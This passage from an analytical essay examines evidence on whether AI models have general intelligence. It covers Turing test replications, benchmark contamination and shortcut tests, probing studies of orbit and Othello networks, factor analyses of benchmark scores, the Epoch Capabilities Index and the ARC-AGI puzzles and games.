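In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran the test in Finland (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They preregistered this prediction, but it was wrong. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models tended to do better.

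Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but might not be able to work out how to do so themselves. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions from the description that the human players received, and the researchers added only a limit on the length of its answers. This suggests that the newer model needed less help, but 36 games are too few to show that the judges were guessing. Their average score was 0.03 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means always right. The reported spread gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36, which includes the score of 0.33 that judges would get if they were right two-thirds of the time.

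*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the game to illustrate a larger argument, and that people came to think of it mainly as a practical contest only from the 1990s. These experiments suggest that passing the test is strong evidence of conversational skill and much weaker evidence of other abilities. Chen and colleagues' case therefore depends mainly on the expert level, where models answer hard questions in many fields.

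### The same answers from different processes

The main reply came from the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. Their paper *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that two systems can give the same answers through very different processes. Its example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do this even with photographs they had never seen. This does not show that the pigeons could reason about people or use the skill anywhere else.

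Their second argument is that developers can train a model on a benchmark's questions or on artificial data that closely resembles them. The model then does well on the test but worse on real tasks that differ only a little from it. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges.

They also complain that people have watered down the meaning of AGI, which originally required flexible competence in many environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the older standard. That definition supports their demand for breadth but not for the right kind of process, because its formula counts only rewards. A lookup table that collected the same rewards as a system that thinks would have the same universal intelligence.

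Similar behaviour in a single setting gives no insight into the underlying process. But an experimenter who wanted to know what the pigeons had learned could also show them cartoons, statues or photographs of empty clothes.

Their direct evidence on language models comes from a study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, an organization that scores news sites against explicit standards. Each model flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but two of the models also rejected about a third of the reliable ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well when it saw only the web address, scoring 0.78 on a common measure of accuracy, against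 0.86 with the homepage. It could not evaluate the content from the address alone, so it must have relied on associations with the name.

Fifty volunteers in Rome and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked criteria, read a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. People and agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Among the other criteria, the agents favoured openness about who owns the site, while the people gave more weight to tone and writing quality.

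People and models differed in both their answers and their criteria in this experiment, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues present it as a case where the two agreed in their answers but reached them differently. On the 27 Italian sites both groups assessed, the agents rejected 77% of those that the people had rated reliable. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents' interest in ownership is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that people withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while models remained confident. The experiment is a poor test of that claim because everyone had to give a verdict of reliable or unreliable. It was also small and used a model that is now old.

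The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the problem is the question that Chen and colleagues ask. In *Turing cycles*, Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities that people are tempted to treat as one thing, as the history of intelligence testing shows. AI may then have human-level intelligence in one sense and not in another. If Magnus is right, experiments can still show how a model solves a certain kind of problem, but they would not give a single answer to whether it has human-level intelligence.

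### What three mechanisms predict

Three very different programs could find the correct answer, 20, to this school problem: "Mia picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. She gives 7 to her brother. How many does she have left?"

The first program is a lookup table that contains this exact question. The second uses two shallow rules, subtracting any number that comes right after a form of "give" and adding all the others. The third uses a general method of working out what each number stands for and how the quantities are related.

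| Version of the problem | Correct answer | Lookup table | Shallow rules | General method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mia becomes Omar | 20 | none | 20 | 20 |
| 12 becomes 31 | 39 | none | 39 | 39 |
| Extra sentence: "3 of Tuesday's apples are small" | 20 | none | 23 | 20 |
| "After giving 7 apples away, Mia has 20 left. She picked 12 on Monday. How many did she pick on Tuesday?" | 15 | none | 25 | 15 |

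A correct answer to the original question doesn't help us identify which program we have. The lookup table fails when the names and numbers change, but the shallow rules and the general method both pass, so the likelihood ratio between those two is one. Only the last two versions of the question distinguish them.

A lookup table could also contain the altered versions, but it would have to be enormous. With 1,000 possible names and 99 possible values for each of the three numbers, this one problem needs about 970 million entries. Pure lookup is therefore a poor explanation of a model that still answers correctly after many such changes. Shallow rules are harder to exclude, because a developer can add more of them. A rule that ignores sentences about size would handle the remark about small apples, and the tester would then have to think of another change.

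Failures also need careful interpretation, because even a person with a good general method can misread a question or make an arithmetic mistake. A model may also recall some answers, use shortcuts for others and reason through the rest.

### Contamination and private tests

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, lets a model behave like a lookup table. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, raised this problem after OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored highly on the bar exam and other tests for people. OpenAI had searched the training data for text matching the test questions, which finds exact copies but can miss reworded questions. Critics cited by Mitchell found that GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did much better on coding problems from before 2021 than on later ones.

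As with ExploitBench, the later problems may be harder. An older model can help separate difficulty from contamination. If a model whose training ended before either set of problems appeared scores 40% on the old set and 35% on the new one, the new set is slightly harder. Suppose a later model, which could have seen the old set in training, scores 90% on the old set and 50% on the new one. Difficulty then probably accounts for about 5 points of its 40-point drop, and contamination is a good explanation for much of the rest.

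Test-makers can also keep their questions private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, which makes the exact questions much less likely to end up in the training data. But if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could record the questions during testing. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes. OpenAI's revised ExploitBench instead uses software flaws that are public but too recent for the model to have trained on.

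Neither precaution excludes programs that rely on shallow rules. A hidden set of apple problems with new names and numbers would defeat the lookup table, but the program that adds and subtracts would still get full marks. Mitchell describes an image classifier that learned to recognize malignant skin tumours partly from the presence of a ruler, because the photographs of harmless tumours usually didn't include one. In another of Mitchell's examples, a system reached human-level scores on a reasoning test by picking up on certain words. Answers that contained "not", for instance, were more likely to be correct. Both shortcuts would still have worked on new images or questions with the same flaw.

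### Changed wording, names and numbers

To test whether a model relies on shortcuts, researchers alter questions so that the shortcuts should no longer work. A business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question. Mitchell wrote another question that tested the same concept in different words, and ChatGPT's answer was incoherent.

Theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people believe, has been tested more systematically. GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 tasks that psychologists had used with children. In one, a bag holds popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label. Asked what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-4 correctly answered "chocolate". Other researchers then tested controlled variations and concluded that GPT-4 and similar models relied on shallow heuristics, rules of thumb that work only in some cases. A variation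 might, for example, make the bag transparent. Sam would then see the popcorn, and a model that still answered "chocolate" would be following the familiar pattern of the story.

Researchers at Apple applied the idea to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned word problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers without changing the solution steps. The models of the time gave inconsistent results across versions of a problem, and their accuracy fell when the numbers changed. Irrelevant sentences, like the one about small apples, also led to wrong answers.

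These results are strong evidence that the models lacked a reliable general method. They do not show that the models had no method, because a lookup table would have failed almost every altered problem. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and irrelevant information confuses people too. To interpret the size of a drop, researchers need to know how much the same changes lower people's scores.

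The models that Mitchell and the Apple researchers tested are two or three years old. Astra now solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so it would be surprising if changing a name in a school problem still made it fail. But the relevant measure for a current model is the difference between its scores on original and altered versions of the same questions, which a high score on one set does not show.

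### Longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, tested a different kind of change. It gave reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Anyone who knows the method for three discs can in principle solve the puzzle for thirty. The models solved the short versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, which the researchers took as a sign that the models did not reason in a general way.

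Critics replied that parts of the test were impossible. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 moves, fifteen take 32,767 and twenty take over a million. Developers limit the length of a model's output, so a model that has to write out every move can run out of room. Some of the other items had no solution, so failing them was not a mistake by the model. In one puzzle, pairs of characters have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

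Small errors also add up. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish seven discs without a mistake in about 88% of attempts, ten discs in about 36%, and fifteen practically never. Its success rate would collapse as discs were added even though it used the correct method throughout, and a person working with a pencil would do no better.

The critics' reply explains failures on very long and impossible puzzles, but it would not explain a failure on a short puzzle that has a solution. A tester can avoid the length problem by asking for a short program that prints the moves and running it with different numbers of discs. This tests whether the model can specify the method. Writing out thousands of moves mostly tests whether it can carry out the method without a slip, which is a useful but different ability. The experiment used models from the first half of 2025.

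### A network that predicts planets

Language models learn from such varied text that researchers can rarely say what a correct internal model would be. Planetary motion is a simpler case. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems.

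Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in the training data.

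They then examined how the network learned new tasks from a little extra data. A learner always has to go beyond its examples, and the way it does so reveals its assumptions. A network that had organized its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them, such as the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

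where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The network predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different, nonsensical formulas. In one, the force depended only on a mass, through the cosine of a cosine, and not on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network relied on separate heuristics that worked for predicting orbits but did not carry over to other tasks.

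This is a clear example of near-perfect performance without the expected mechanism. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 500 was next to bin 501. It learned the layout of space only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

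Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then examined the networks with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. A result of 1 means that the probe's estimates are perfect.

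| What the network could see | Probe for gravitational force | Probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| The last 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it calculated forces. The equations of motion make this understandable. Over a short time step,

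next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions can't extrapolate from a long curve, so it needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

The experiment shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's mechanism, which weakens the claim that they only ever learn unrelated tricks. It also strengthens the warning against judging by performance alone, because the networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions than the ones that calculated forces. Choosing the network with the best score would have meant choosing the less general mechanism.

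The two mechanisms should make different predictions after an unusual event. Suppose a collision changes a planet's speed halfway round its orbit. A network that calculates forces from the last two positions could soon follow the new path, while one that fits an ellipse to the last hundred would still be using positions from the old orbit. Chen and colleagues define a world model as the ability to answer questions about changed circumstances, so by their definition the network that fits an ellipse would have at best a limited one.

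Both teams used networks trained only on simulated orbits. The network in the first experiment had 109 million weights, far fewer than a leading language model. Language models are also trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. The orbit experiments are therefore little evidence about whether Astra understands gravity, but they show that accurate prediction does not establish that a network has learned the underlying law.

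### Looking inside the network

Researchers have run similar tests with the board game Othello, training a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and checking whether it keeps track of the pieces. Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network, whose top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time or more. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information needed to choose a legal move and lost some of the rest.

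This affected what the networks could learn next. Vafa and colleagues gave them new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting whether black or white has more pieces. The networks whose assumptions matched the real board more closely did better.

Other researchers have traced the calculations inside networks. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one of a network trained on Othello and one of arithmetic, that found "bags of heuristics" rather than a single coherent procedure. Such a network combines many small rules, each covering some of the cases.

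Both failed and successful probes can mislead. In a network trained on Othello, a simple probe gives different results depending on whether the researcher describes the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong description. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, if they move a piece on the network's internal board, its choice of legal moves should change to match.

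No one has fully explained how a leading language model solves hard problems. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that we lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged. Chen and colleagues do not think they need one to credit the models with intelligence, since we credit people with intelligence without knowing how their brains produce it.

Finding that a system relies on a bag of heuristics would not settle whether it has general intelligence, because people also combine memory and shortcuts with general procedures. Someone multiplying 25 by 16 mentally may recall that four 25s make 100, check the last digit, and use the method taught in school only if they get stuck. The important question is whether the system has a general procedure to fall back on when its shortcuts fail. Researchers can investigate this by giving it problems for which its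 known shortcuts produce the wrong answer.

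## Whether test scores share a common factor

A language model that does well on a mathematics test usually does well on tests of law, history and programming too. One explanation is that all these tests draw on a single general ability. Another is that developers who spend more on a model improve many separate skills at once. Researchers have tried to decide between these explanations using statistical methods that psychologists developed to study people.

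### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better memories and spatial skills. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind the pattern. In the simplest version of this model,

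score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

Scores and g are measured in standard deviations from the average. A test's loading is its correlation with g. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, including luck, and is unrelated to g and to the specific part of any other test.

Two tests then have only g in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. If both loadings are 0.8, the tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for, which is also 64% here. In people, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, averaged over a whole set of tests.

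Factor analysis reverses this calculation and estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. If the model fits, one number per person summarizes many scores well, but this does not show that a single ability produces the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the statistical summary psychometric g and the supposed cause psychological g, and lists several theories that accept psychometric g without psychological g.

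The oldest of these, from Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test uses 64 of them at random. Two tests will share about 41, which gives a correlation of 41/64, or 0.64. Two tests that each had a loading of 0.8 on a general factor would have the same correlation, but there is no general ability in this example.

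### The same statistics for language models

Researchers apply the method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the tests' loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81.

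Others have since found a dominant factor with different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed results from a benchmarking company. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results from thousands of openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
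|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |

The percentages are not fully comparable because Kearns leaves out the variance specific to each test, while Krakauer uses principal component analysis, which gives higher figures when there are few tests. With five tests that all correlate 0.64, it would give 71% instead of 64%.

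Still, the factor looks stronger in models than in people. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the difference to more precise measurement, since models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

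A strong factor is evidence about how abilities are related, but not much evidence about whether a system has reached human level. Halving every model's scores would leave the correlations exactly the same. The 591 models answered only 49% of the questions correctly on average, and 18% on a set of school word problems. Ilić and Gignac accept that a strong factor is compatible with poor performance, and think of general ability as something that can exist at any level, as it does in people.

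### What the tests measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns explains two ways to check it with correlations. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a geography test. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the tests measure mathematics in particular.

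AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in different categories. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. High scores on many benchmarks are therefore far from independent pieces of evidence for general intelligence.

Categories from human psychology may not suit models either. Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities to appear below the general factor, but the data did not fit that structure. They had grouped two mathematics tests and a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story under reasoning. The story test correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with the mathematics tests, but 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. This is a reason to be cautious about definitions of AGI that borrow their list of abilities from research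 on people, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. Kearns describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes such conflicting results to test sets that are not diverse enough to reveal the structure of the models' abilities.

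Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology that standard benchmarks do not cover. The models had to complete patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens, and work out a card-sorting rule that changed without warning. Their average score on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. But scores on the pattern puzzles, when shown as images, barely correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks (0.09).

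The models also struggled with different things than people did. In the search for tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. Several models had the full record and still scored near zero on the harder image version. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a text description as well as the image. These models are about a year older than Astra, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment still shows that a factor drawn from mostly text-based tests can miss abilities that nearly all people have.

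### Changes in the factor over time

Krakauer's five tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Newer models tend to be better at all of these, which makes the scores rise together. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

The factor also seemed to weaken over time. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. In a later group it accounted for only 64%, but that figure comes from four models and four tests. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers first following the same approach of larger networks and more data, then beginning to specialize in programming, tool use or long chains of reasoning.

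This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink and random errors matter more, which also weakens correlations. Krakauer used a permutation test, which shuffles the scores many times to see how large a factor chance would produce. The test found only one factor in each group of seven. The group of four was too small to test.

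Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. Once the factor was subtracted, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests were negative. But this mostly follows from the arithmetic. The factor weights the five tests nearly equally, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school mathematics correlated 0.53 with programming.

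### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks, much as a teacher can compare two exams that the same students sat. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

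For example, the ARC puzzles and a machine-learning test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 72% on ARC and 59% on WeirdML. Suppose a model scores 72% and 45% instead. Its ARC score implies a capability of 150, and its WeirdML score implies about 143. The index gives each model only one capability, so it can't fit both scores exactly, and the remaining difference is the part of the model's performance that one scale can't explain.

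These differences are usually small. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that an earlier version of the index, with 39 benchmarks, matched the actual scores very well. It calls the main pattern in the remaining differences "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. This pattern suggests that part of a model's profile depends on who built it.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialized model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field. The good fit also applies only to differences between models. If people were placed on the same scale, a benchmark that is easy for people and hard for models would need a different difficulty value for each group.

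### Computation as the common factor

The main objection to inferring a general ability is that something else could make the scores rise together. Suppose two test scores each correlate 0.8 with the amount of training computation and have nothing else in common. The scores will then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. This calculation is the same as in the one-factor model, with computation in place of g.

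We can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree among models with the same amount of computation:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²)]

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two tests, and r_AC and r_BC are their correlations with computation. In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation is zero. If the correlation between the tests were 0.73, the partial correlation would be 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, and something besides computation would have to explain the remaining correlation.

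Kearns made a similar check with the number of weights in each model. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Ilić and Gignac's results also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The rank correlation between size and the general factor they found was 0.62. Two tests that each correlated 0.62 with size and had nothing else in common would correlate only 0.38 with each other, far less than the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac observed.

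But size is an imperfect substitute for computation, which also depends on how much text a model trains on. In the earlier example, where computation fully explains the correlation between the tests, each test would correlate 0.64 with size if size correlated 0.8 with computation. Removing the effect of size would then leave a correlation of about 0.39 between the tests. The 0.48 that Kearns found is therefore only weak evidence that the tests share something besides computation.

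Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size, because it disappeared in a new statistical model that took size into account. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. However, the new model also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With the curve but without size, the figures were 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and size made almost no difference. The new model predicted scores on unseen tests somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

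Even a partial correlation of zero would not rule out a general ability. Extra computation might improve a hundred skills separately, or it might improve one general ability that all the tests draw on. If computation alone determined that ability, models with equal computation would have equal ability, and their scores would differ only in the parts specific to each test. Under both accounts, the correlation would be 0.64 overall and zero at fixed computation, so we cannot tell from these correlations which is true.

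### Related models and training for the tests

Another objection is that models are not independent individuals. Developers often make a new model by adjusting an existing one, so a sample of 500 models could be 50 variants of each of ten originals. Ilić and Gignac reply that they got similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, filtered in different ways. But the filter for the smallest sample compared the models' names and sizes, so it could miss variants of the same original that have very different names. Krakauer used well-known releases from seven organizations, which reduces this problem but leaves few models to analyse.

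Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and can prepare a model for all of them. A company that puts more effort into this than its rivals will score higher across these benchmarks, so the scores will correlate even if it prepares for each test separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that such preparation can inflate its index.

The best way to answer this objection is to use tests that developers had little reason to prepare for. Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They found a correlation of 0.86 between neuropsychological tests and standard benchmarks, and preparing for popular benchmarks would not obviously help a model search boxes for tokens, as one of the neuropsychological tests requires. But the ten models also differed in other ways, so the objection about computation still applies.

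### Training one skill and testing others

Dhar and colleagues think that evaluators don't need to assume a single underlying ability. In their thought experiment, an engineer builds a robot for handball, badminton and polo by training it on all three, without assuming that "athletic intelligence" exists. But the reason test scores correlate matters for predicting performance on untested tasks. A model with high scores should do fairly well on a new kind of task if the scores come from a common ability, but there is much less reason to expect this if they come from separate preparation.

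An experiment could distinguish the two accounts better than more correlations could. Researchers would make two copies of a model and give both the same amount of extra training, one on mathematics and the other on ordinary text. They would then test both on skills that the extra training didn't cover, such as interpreting contracts or detecting sarcasm. If the skills are separate, the mathematics copy should outperform the other copy only at mathematics and closely related work. If the mathematics training improved a common ability, that copy should also do better on the other tests.

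Improvement in an untrained skill such as programming would be weak evidence, because programming and mathematics share many methods. The two copies should use the same amount of computation when they answer. Otherwise, the copy trained on mathematics might do better only because it had learned to write longer solutions. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with other trained skills, since training on mathematics could be unusually helpful.

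The factor studies compare finished models, so they cannot provide this evidence. Kearns describes the thesis's method as purely observational and suggests that researchers intervene on the parts of a network linked to an ability. The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues comes closer, since it tested whether a network trained to predict the paths of planets could easily learn to predict forces. It could not, but the network was too small and specialized for this result to show much about whether skills carry over in large language models.

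## Puzzles and games designed to be new to the system

Another way to test whether skills carry over is to give a system tasks it has had no chance to practise. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. The first version appeared in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the series and runs a yearly contest.

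### Puzzles on coloured grids

Versions 1 and 2 consist of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid, and every cell must be correct. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge that children don't have by about age four.

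In a simple invented puzzle of this kind, each input grid contains red and blue shapes, and the output is a short row of cells.

| Grid | Red shapes | Blue shapes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | three of one cell each | one of two cells | three red cells |
| Example 2 | two of four cells each | three of one cell each | three blue cells |
| Example 3 | four of three cells each | one of one cell | four red cells |
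| Test | one of nine cells | two of two cells each | ? |

After the first example, a solver might guess that the colour covering more cells wins. The second example rules this out, because red covers eight cells and blue only three. The solver might then guess that the colour with the smaller shapes wins, but this fails on the third example. The remaining idea is that the colour with more shapes wins, and the row has one cell for each of its shapes. The answer to the test is therefore two blue cells.

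People find the real puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%. Version 2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one from version 1. At least two members of the public solved each version 2 puzzle.

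Programs took longer to improve. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden version 1 puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in 2024 was 53.5%, achieved with test-time training, in which a program adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. On version 2, the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24.03%. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported 37.6% as the best verified score for a commercial model and 54% for a system that the startup Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

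Some of this progress may come from practice with the format. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions by computer, and train it on the correct ones. ARC Prize found a hint of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

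Low scores on these puzzles are weak evidence of general ability, because very limited programs can achieve them. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a search program that has no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

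Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go".

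The games test four abilities: exploration (acting to get information), modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting (working out what to aim for), and planning and execution. A public game called cd82 involves all four. A player tries the keys and finds that one rotates a container and another dips it or pours paint. The player has to work out that the container's direction determines which side gets the paint, and that the pattern in the top-left corner is a target to copy, then plan the turns and dips that will reproduce it. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 completed all six levels.

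ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models failed at such games in spring 2026. By its sixth move in cd82, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified both the rotation and the paint, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour. In another game, ka59, Opus completed the first level on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The error did not matter there, but the second level depended on the real rule, and Opus never recovered from it.

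### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. It paid participants about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and allowed them one attempt at each game. There were 486 participants according to the technical report and 458 according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

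This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person solves far fewer. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did.

The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people:

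level score = (human baseline / system's actions)²

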